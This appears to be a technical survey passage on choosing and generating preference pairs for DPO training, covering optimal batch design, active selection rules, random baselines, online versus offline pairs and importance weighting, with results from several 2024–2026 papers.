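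Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing a whole batch of measurements in advance. Active learning means choosing a few at a time, using the answers so far to choose the next ones. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether such methods beat a simple baseline.

### Choosing a whole batch in advance

Han and colleagues look for the distribution $D$ over pairs that leaves the trained policy with the smallest shortfall, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)$. For a pair $e$, let $g(e)$ be the gradient of its implicit margin with respect to the parameters. A label on $e$ carries information about the parameters only along $g(e)$, and two nearly identical responses have a $g(e)$ close to zero, so comparing them reveals almost nothing. The average over the design is the information matrix

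$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^\top\big].$$

For any direction $v$ in parameter space, $v^\top\Sigma_D v$ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about $v$. A second matrix, the Fisher information, measures how strongly each direction affects what the policy writes. It is $I=\mathbb{E}\big[s\,s^\top\big]$, where $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a response drawn from the policy. The argument combines the two matrices:

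1. The shortfall is, up to constant factors, $(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$, where $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $\theta^*$ the optimal ones. Errors in directions that hardly affect the output cost little.
2. DPO is a logistic regression on the implicit margins, so the covariance of its errors is of order $\Sigma_D^{-1}/n$ for $n$ labels.
3. The shortfall is therefore of order $\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

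Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a lower bound, averaged over possible values of $\theta^*$, for any method that learns from the same comparisons. The bounds match up to constant factors, so the design with the smallest trace is optimal up to a constant factor.

Suppose there are only two directions, and an error along the first adds nine times as much to the shortfall as an equal error along the second. Half of the available pairs differ only along the first direction and half only along the second, each with a $g$ of length 1. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to pairs that differ along the first direction, the trace is $9/q+1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 20, while the best split, $q=3/4$, gives 16, so the even split needs 25% more labels for the same shortfall. With $q=1$, no labels measure the second direction and the trace is infinite.

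*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a different criterion, D-optimal design, is particularly popular in this field, and that Kveton and co-workers adapted it to DPO. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix. In the example, that means maximising $q(1-q)$, which gives the even split because the determinant does not depend on which errors matter to the policy.

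The ideal design depends on the unknown $\theta^*$, so Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead. This loses some efficiency, but the loss has a bound that depends on how far the optimum is from the reference model.

1. Generate a pool of responses with the SFT model, and represent each response by the hidden vector $\phi$ that the model computes at its last token.
2. For each candidate pair, approximate $g(e)$ by $\beta(\phi_a-\phi_b)$, the scaled difference between the two vectors.
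3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the SFT model's log-probabilities from $\phi$. Convert the predictions into probabilities over each prompt's responses, and use the average covariance of $\phi$ under them as an estimate $\hat I$.
4. Find the weights $w_e$ that minimise $\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat I\,(\lambda\mathbf{1}+\sum_e w_e\,g_e g_e^\top)^{-1}\big)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and a small $\lambda$ keeps the sum invertible.
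5. Treat the weights as probabilities, draw pairs without replacement, and send them to annotators.

The rule needs neither labels nor a reward model. It also discourages redundant pairs, because a pair adds little if others already cover the same direction.

The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy is a softmax over scores that vary smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the optimal policy exactly. All labelling happens in one round before training, so early labels can't affect which pairs are chosen later. The upper bound applies only above a number of labels that grows with the number of parameters. One experiment trains GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 175 pairs. At that scale the theorem motivates the rule, but experiments have to justify using it.

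In simulations with a known reward, the design computed from the reference model did almost as well as the one computed from the true optimum, and both did better than choosing pairs uniformly. Sampling responses from the reference model did poorly. This method resembles the usual practice of having the model write two responses and an annotator compare them.

The IMDb experiment starts from GPT-2-large fine-tuned on film reviews and uses a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first test, the rule chose 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and the baseline took the first 175. In the second, each of 175 prompts had eight responses, and the rule chose one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the baseline compared the first two responses. The rule gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence in both tests, over 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of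 the second. Each run drew a fresh pool, so taking the first items should be about as good as choosing at random.

The baseline on Anthropic's HH data is less convincing. The pool held 160,800 pairs, one per prompt, so the rule could choose among prompts but not among responses. Han and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 50% or 60% of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers to 500 test prompts with the dataset's chosen responses. The design had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures. But the baseline used the first 50% or 60% of the pool. If the pool is ordered by topic or source, that slice would leave out kinds of dialogue that a random sample would include.

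### Letting earlier labels guide the next choice

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) alternate between labelling and training. In each round, the current model writes two responses to each of several thousand prompts. They rank the pairs by a score, have GPT-4 label the top 128, and use DPO to train the original model afresh on all the labels so far.

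They tested two scores. The entropy of a prompt is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the model's own responses, estimated from eight samples. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Certainty is the absolute implicit margin, $|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|$, and the method selects pairs with large margins. The combined method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margins. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over nine runs, for models with about 0.8 billion parameters. The comparison is with the initial model on IMDb and with a human-written summary on TL;DR.

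| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDb | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDb | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Muldrew and colleagues found that certainty beat random selection by one to six points, with standard errors mostly about one point. Entropy alone added little, so they recommend certainty alone. With only the first 128 labels, the methods did not clearly differ, which is expected because every implicit margin is zero before training.

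Their explanation is that the model is sometimes confidently wrong about wide-margin pairs, and DPO gives these mistakes a large weight. The batches chosen by certainty did contain many such mistakes. But when a confident prediction is correct, labeling the pair teaches the model almost nothing. If the model is wrong about pairs with an absolute margin $m$ with probability $q$, their average weight is $q\,\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m)$. This exceeds 0.5, the weight of a pair with zero margin, only if $q$ is above one half, meaning the model is wrong about these pairs more often than it is right.

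Another possible source of the gain is a preference for pairs with a long $g(e)$, whose responses differ a lot and which the trace criterion also favours. Early in training, a pair's implicit margin is roughly the inner product of $g(e)$ with the change in the parameters so far, so ranking by its absolute size tends to pick these pairs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) instead trains on the model's own prediction in place of a human label when the model is very confident which response is better. This saves money if confident predictions are usually right, but it reinforces the mistakes that the certainty rule is meant to find.

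### Changing how the responses are sampled

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates responses instead of choosing among finished ones. For a pair with true reward gap $\Delta^*$ and implicit margin $\Delta_\theta$, DPO's average update is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, while the gradient of the true objective $J$ contains $\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta$. Where the sigmoid flattens, DPO's update is smaller for the same difference between gap and margin. For example, $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ is 0.38 when the gap is 2 and the margin is 0, but only 0.10 when the gap is 4 and the margin is 2, although the difference is 2 in both cases.

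PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback) compensates by producing wide-margin pairs more often. Half the time, it samples both responses from the policy as usual. The other half, it changes the scores, $h$, that the model uses to pick each token. It draws one response with $(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other with $(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$, which moves part of the way back to the reference model.

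The exact version of the method samples each pair with the policy's own probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $1/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$, where $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The push is approximately $\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)(\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta)$, so the factor cancels the slope and leaves $\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta$, the difference that the true objective requires. The factor is about 2.4 times as large for a pair with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.

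Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF prompts, using a reward model instead of human annotators. In the second round of iterative DPO, PILAF reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. It matched the baselines' final rewards with about 40% less training. In online DPO the final rewards were almost equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF's divergence was 15.4, compared with 21.5. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation, with no extra labels. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would prefer the answers. PILAF can't improve the first batch, because the policy and the reference model are still identical at that point.

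Feng and colleagues also derive an information matrix, but they multiply each $g(e)g(e)^\top$ by the variance of the label, $\sigma(\Delta^*)\sigma(-\Delta^*)$. This factor is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and 0.018 when the gap $\Delta^*$ is 4, so the most informative pairs are similar in quality but very different in content. Han and colleagues absorb this factor into the constants of their bounds.

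The factor measures how much a label improves an estimate that is already nearly right, when there are enough labels to average out the noise. Early in training, when labels are few, a wide true gap matters more. This difference may explain why the factor seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that pairs with near-zero margins train badly.

### Random pairs as the baseline

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of active selection in current models, reported in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used online DPO to train four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions (UltraFeedback). For active selection, they used the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which selects first by entropy and then by the widest implicit margins. The baseline drew pairs at random from the same kind of pool, with the same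 number of labels and training steps.

The judges were DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. Each cell below gives the percentage win rate over the SFT model, first for random selection and then for active selection, averaged over three runs.

| Task and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
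| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86 / 88 | 60 / 61 | 55 / 76 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 74 / 97 | 98 / 97 | 79 / 97 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77 / 73 | 61 / 62 | 74 / 73 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 86 / 79 | 85 / 66 | 69 / 65 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96 / 92 | 89 / 88 | 93 / 82 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 93 / 72 | 62 / 64 | 70 / 69 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 81 / 44 | 74 / 63 | 77 / 62 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 46 / 53 | 43 / 62 | 53 / 56 |

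The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on UltraFeedback with the GPT-5 judges. Random selection won 53 to 58% of comparisons, and active selection won 49 to 52%. Across all 27 combinations, random selection had the higher average in 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection led by more than seven points in five combinations, and in each of those the random runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more.

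Some of those runs had collapsed. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and with the DeBERTa judge, some policies with win rates above 0.9 had lost more than 10 points of accuracy. One Llama model, asked what naphthalene does, replied with a remark about an election. In a Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 0.7. A model can therefore be badly damaged and still have a high win rate from the judge that supplied its labels, a case of reward over-optimisation.

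Active selection helped most clearly by preventing such collapses in Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, with standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4, with standard deviations below one point. The large average drop and spread with random pairs and the Beaver judge are consistent with one collapsed run and two normal ones.

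This protection did not hold in every setting. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods, and with DeBERTa it was the active runs of Llama-3.2-3B that collapsed. Random selection had six average losses of more than nine points, and active selection had three. These counts are weak evidence of a difference, because a method that collapses in one run out of three still has a 30% chance of not collapsing in any of three runs.

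Active selection took 180.9 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, compared with 8.95 for random selection, or about 20 times as long. The extra time goes into generating candidates and computing their scores. It is hard to justify when an automatic judge labels pairs almost for free. It matters much less with human experts, since about three more minutes on one GPU may cost less than a few careful comparisons. Even with experts, though, active selection is only worthwhile if it produces a better model from the same labels, and here it usually didn't.

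### Can both 2026 results be right?

Han and colleagues chose one batch of pairs before training, while Oh and colleagues chose new pairs throughout training. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from a current, well-pretrained policy are already such good training material that selection adds little. That may be part of the explanation, but the IMDb test also drew its eight responses per prompt from the model about to be trained, and selection helped there. Muldrew and colleagues also report a small online test on IMDb in which selecting by certainty beat random selection, so online training doesn't rule out a gain from selection.

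The selection rules may matter more. Taking the highest-ranked pairs can fill a batch with near-repetitions, whereas the trace criterion gives little weight to a direction that other pairs already cover. Entropy and implicit margins also sum over tokens, so both tend to be larger for long answers. A random sample avoids these biases without extra computation. Oh and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against one uncertainty rule in online DPO, but we can infer little from them about designs that spread the labels out.

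*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that another kind of adaptive rule does beat random pairs. For every prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each write a response, giving 435 possible pairs. A set of small reward networks predicts each response's quality, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. One rule, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling, draws two plausible sets of rewards and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. Another, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest quality gap that is plausible given the uncertainty. A language model labels the chosen pair, and the reward networks then train on the new labels.

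Averaged over four prompt datasets, both rules outperformed random pairs and existing active-learning methods, including one that picks the most uncertain pair. Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating other datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Their rules select pairs with a wide quality gap, in line with Geng and colleagues' work. Answers from 30 different models probably vary far more than repeated samples from one policy, which gives the rules a wider range of pairs to choose from, but generating 30 responses per prompt takes additional compute.

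A direct comparison would start from one SFT model and one pool of responses, and give each method the same number of labels. It would include a truly random sample, the trace design, the certainty rule and a rule that targets wide gaps. Each would run both as a single batch and online, where the trace design would be recomputed from the current policy each round. The budgets should range from a few hundred labels to tens of thousands, because the IMDb gains came at 175 pairs and any advantage may shrink as labels accumulate. The labels should come from people, or at least from a judge that plays no part in the evaluation, and the results should include benchmark accuracy as well as win rate. Each method needs more than three runs, because a single collapse can move an average by ten points.

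## Does it help if the model being trained writes the pairs?

Careful selection and labelling can't help much if the pool doesn't contain the mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, makes an arithmetic slip 35% of the time and misreads the question 5% of the time. If the dataset comes from another model that mostly misreads questions, DPO lowers the probability of an error that was already rare and has no direct effect on the slips. If the model writes both responses itself, 42% of the pairs contain a correct answer and a slip, and only 6% contain a correct answer and a misreading. Training then focuses on the most common error, and once that error fades, sampling from the model again reveals which errors remain.

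A response can be off-policy because another model wrote it, or because an earlier version of the model being trained did. Studies often test the two together, but the evidence that off-policy pairs make training less effective is much stronger for pairs from an earlier version than for pairs from another model.

### Why DPO needs broad coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the advantage of online training in terms of coverage. They assume that the reference model writes the responses in the dataset. Global coverage then means that some finite number $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

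$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A policy may put all its probability on a single response, so if the reference model gives some response a probability of one in a million, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least a million. Local coverage requires a similar bound, $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

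Song and colleagues bound how far DPO and RLHF fall short of the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective $J$. The bound for DPO is of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}$, where $e$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The bound for RLHF, which trains a reward model on the same pairs and then samples from the policy, is of order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}$.

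DPO needs the stronger condition because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Take three responses, A, B and C, and a reference model that writes only A and B. Suppose the implicit rewards DPO learns for A and B are both 0.1 too low. The margin between them is still right, so the error doesn't change the loss. But at $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward that is 0.1 too low divides a response's probability by $e^{1}\approx 2.7$. A and B together keep 37% of the probability, and the other 63% goes to C, which is in none of the comparisons. Since the reference model never writes C, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that a policy like this exists whenever global coverage fails, however well the policy fits the data, but they don't prove that training will find it.

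RLHF avoids this outcome by measuring the divergence on the policy's own responses. The reference model has zero divergence, and the trained policy must score at least as well on the RLHF objective, so $\beta$ times its divergence can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, and coverage matters only for policies within that divergence of the reference model.

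These bounds are too loose to predict the size of the gap in a real model. A language model gives every response some probability, but a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.1 has probability $10^{-100}$, which makes the DPO bound useless. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can also be exponentially large. Their "online" method is reinforcement learning against a reward model, and they leave training on newly labelled pairs to later work.

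A method called HyPO tests the mechanism by running DPO on the fixed pairs and also sampling unlabelled responses from the current policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. On TL;DR summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. HyPO used no new labels, so some of the benefit of sampling from the policy comes from limiting its drift.

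### What the 2024 experiments found

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compared online and offline training using the same preference labels. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policies trained directly on those labels. The online policies wrote new pairs throughout training, and a smaller preference model trained on the same labels judged them. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters and used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one.

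A policy can score higher just by moving further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The online policies generally had higher win rates at a given divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the online policies' advantage, because the offline runs covered a range of learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

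To find the cause, they saved every pair from an online run. Training a fresh copy of the model on those pairs in their original order reproduces the run. When they shuffled the same pairs and trained on them again, the result on most of the datasets was little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. A pair therefore seems to be most useful around the time the model might write it itself.

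Higher-quality responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which had a high win rate, write both responses in every pair. Offline training on these pairs produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. In the pairs written by the online policy, both responses were far above the student's level, as in the two Qwen pairings that made Geng and colleagues' student worse. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that good chosen responses matter most.

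The offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly when used as classifiers, while the online policies ranked about 50% or less correctly. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Likelihood displacement may partly explain this, since the chosen responses became less likely in all the runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

Tang and colleagues also tried plain SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, but shuffled online pairs now did about as well as pairs in their original order. This suggests the order matters mainly when the loss also lowers the probability of the worse responses. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not remove it. All of these were T5 models, an older design, so it is uncertain how well the effect sizes carry over to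 current models.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh samples help. In their synthetic tasks the reward depended only on a response's length, so they always knew the best answer. They varied how many responses the model wrote before each round of updates, because the last responses in a larger batch are more out of date when the model trains on them.

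When the reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples led to faster learning and better results. When it favoured the average length in the dataset, about 203, freshness made almost no difference. The largest gains came when the preference data also had a very different distribution of lengths from the starting model's responses. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of human preferences, fresher samples again gave higher rewards.

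Tajwar and colleagues separately tested the downward push on rejected responses by comparing DPO with SFT on the chosen responses alone. DPO did much better when good responses were unlikely at the start and about the same when they were already common. Online DPO, which combines fresh samples with a downward push, beat methods with only one of them on the two harder length tasks. They argue that SFT spreads probability over all the good responses in the data, whereas fresh sampling and the downward push each let the model concentrate on a few of them quickly.

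### How fresh do the pairs have to be?

Tang and colleagues' results with light shuffling suggested that slightly old pairs are good enough. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured this directly in a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained it with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Training is fully online if that model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed, and they call everything in between semi-online.

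They trained separate models for mathematics and for general instructions. For mathematics, an automatic checker marked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4), and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts (judged by GPT-4o).

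| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
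| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The starting model itself wrote the offline pairs, so the offline runs were not affected by another model's style or mistakes. But because the pairs were never refreshed during training, these runs scored 5 points lower than online DPO on Math500 and 30 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, refreshing the pairs every 100 updates closed the whole gap. General instructions may need more frequent refreshes, since the run that refreshed its pairs every 10 updates nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard.

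Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and which one scored higher depended on the test. How often the samples are renewed therefore seems to matter more than which of these two losses is used.

The standard errors on the mathematics tests, 1.1 to 1.6 points for Math500, were calculated from repeated answers by the trained models, not repeated training runs, so small differences between rows mean little. In some runs the reference model was refreshed along with the generator, which weakened the constraint keeping the trained model close to its starting point as well as renewing the pairs. Neither point casts doubt on the main result on AlpacaEval 2, where the gap between offline DPO and every refreshed version was at least 25 points.

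In a smaller experiment, offline DPO did better than online DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, ran both on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. They suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases. However, they tested only one language, used 16 responses per prompt online but 64 offline, and call the result suggestive. It does show that fresh pairs may not help when the possible gain is small and an imperfect reward model labels them.

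### Does it matter who wrote them?

The main CROCO experiments test whether it matters which model writes the pairs. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in every language, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B on one pair per prompt. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model. The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on EuroEval, a collection of tests in European languages, after training on all seven languages together.

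| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own pairs | aya-3B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The model's own pairs did better than aya-3B's in five of the seven languages, but the average gains were only 0.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. Including the results from training on each language separately, the model's own pairs improved the score in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points, while aya-3B's pairs never improved it by more than 1.7.

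Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the difference comes from which model wrote the data, not from the data's quality. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the only outside model, aya-3B, was a third the size of the student, EuroLLM-9B. Aya-3B also sampled its responses at a temperature of 0.1, while EuroLLM-9B used 0.7. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely wording, so aya-3B's 64 responses were probably much more alike and gave the reward model less variety to choose from. A fairer comparison would use an outside model of similar strength with the same sampling settings.

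Pan and colleagues generated rejected responses with the model they were training and mixed these into their UltraFeedback pairs. With the best chosen responses, replacing 10% of the data in this way raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poorer chosen responses, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% added nothing in either case. With the best chosen responses, however, the score on TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

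What happens when the policy writes every rejected response and the chosen ones stay fixed? At the first update every pair has the same weight, so the average step is a push towards the chosen responses and an equal push away from the policy's own. The second push averages to zero. Raising the probability of some responses always lowers that of others, and over a model's own samples the two effects cancel exactly:

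$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

This leaves SFT on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is small, training remains approximately equivalent to this later on, with a mild KL penalty added. In their experiments, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses.

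Zhang, Basirat and Elliott cite this theorem to explain why online DPO did poorly in Danish, but it doesn't apply there. When the policy writes both responses and a reward model sorts them, the rejected responses are the policy's worse ones rather than a random sample of what it writes, so the pushes don't cancel and the policy learns from the difference. Having the policy write both responses is therefore quite different from having it write only one.

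### What another model's pairs can add

Off-policy pairs, which other models write, can still produce most of the gain. Pan and colleagues' model started at 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and reached 34.5% with no on-policy responses and 39.4% with 10% on-policy responses. Other models' responses thus account for about four-fifths of the total gain. Geng and colleagues used pairs from two small Qwen models, neither of which was the model being trained, and matched the results of training on the Tulu 3 preference data.

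Fixed pools of pairs also take less compute and labelling to reuse. For each language, the CROCO procedure generated and scored 1.28 million responses to obtain 20,000 pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 8 GPUs to generate responses alongside the 32 that did the training. Semi-online training reduces the waiting because it can generate many responses in parallel between refreshes, but each new response still has to be scored. If people do the labelling, the larger problem is that their labels go out of date as the model changes, whereas a fixed pool can also be used to train later models.

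The hardest limit on self-generated pairs is that a model can't learn from a response it never samples. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 1.6% in 16 attempts and 6% in 64. Without a correct answer, there is no useful pair. Lanchantin and colleagues skip any mathematics prompt whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, which removed roughly half of the mathematics prompts from each batch in their runs on mixed tasks. More training on easier problems may eventually let the model solve some of the hard ones, but a single correct answer from another model completes the pair immediately.

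Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling helped most when the best responses were rare, but in their task a slightly shorter response was always slightly better, so the model could reach very short responses in small steps, each within the range of what it already wrote. In mathematics, an answer that is nearly right gets the same score of zero from an automatic checker as one that is completely wrong. Sampling from the policy works well when the reward rises gradually as responses improve, and outside responses are most valuable when it doesn't.

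### Reweighting old pairs

If sampling is too expensive, one can try to correct for the age of the pairs instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), does this with importance weights. The method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

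A pair gets a weight of one quarter if the policy now writes each response half as often as the reference model did, and a weight of 4 if it writes each twice as often. The weighted loss, averaged over enough pairs from the reference model, equals the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy.

The weighting is meant to restore a KL penalty that offline DPO loses. For a small implicit margin $m$, the DPO loss is approximately

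$$-\log\sigma(m)\approx\log 2-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards the correct ranking, and the last term discourages large margins in either direction. If the policy has just written both responses, the average gradient of the last term is $\beta^2/2$ times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model, so the penalty acts on what the policy currently writes. On old pairs, the penalty restrains the policy only on responses it may no longer write. This could also help explain why shuffling the online pairs did so much damage in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

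Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with four possible actions and a known reward. When $\beta$ is large and the best policy lies close to the reference model, the squared term's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient, with or without weights. As $\beta$ falls and the policy moves away, the unweighted gradient diverges from the KL gradient and can point the opposite way, while the weighted gradient stays aligned with it. For language models, they report that weighting reduces over-optimisation, especially at low $\beta$, and outperforms other ways of regularising offline training designed for the same problem, though this is an easier test than matching online DPO.

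It probably falls short of that, because the formula assumes that the reference model wrote the responses. In UltraFeedback, 17 other models wrote them, so the correct denominator would be those models' probabilities, which are usually unavailable. The weights also can't supply a label for a response that isn't in the pool.

Even when the reference model wrote every pair, a few pairs soon carry most of the weight. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, a KL divergence of only 1 makes 1,000 weighted pairs about as informative as 18 fresh ones. The DPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarisation test had divergences of 45 and 69. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which prevents extreme updates but biases the estimate. The cap doesn't help pairs with very small weights, and most pairs end up that way as the policy moves away from the model that wrote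 them. Small weights shrink the updates, so part of the benefit may come from training slowing down before the policy drifts too far.

Importance weights are most reliable when the policy has changed little since the responses were written. Semi-online training keeps that change small by refreshing the pairs. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, it matched online DPO without importance weights.

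## How are pairs drawn from the model during training?

Online DPO and iterative DPO run the same loop at different speeds.

1. Copy the policy's current weights to a generator, the copy of the model that writes responses.
2. Sample $N$ responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. Score them with a reward model, a judge or, for problems with known answers, an automatic checker.
4. Make a pair from two of the responses, or skip the prompt if no two of them differ enough.
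5. Update the policy with the DPO loss.
6. Return to step 2 for the next batch, or to step 1 if it is time to refresh the generator.

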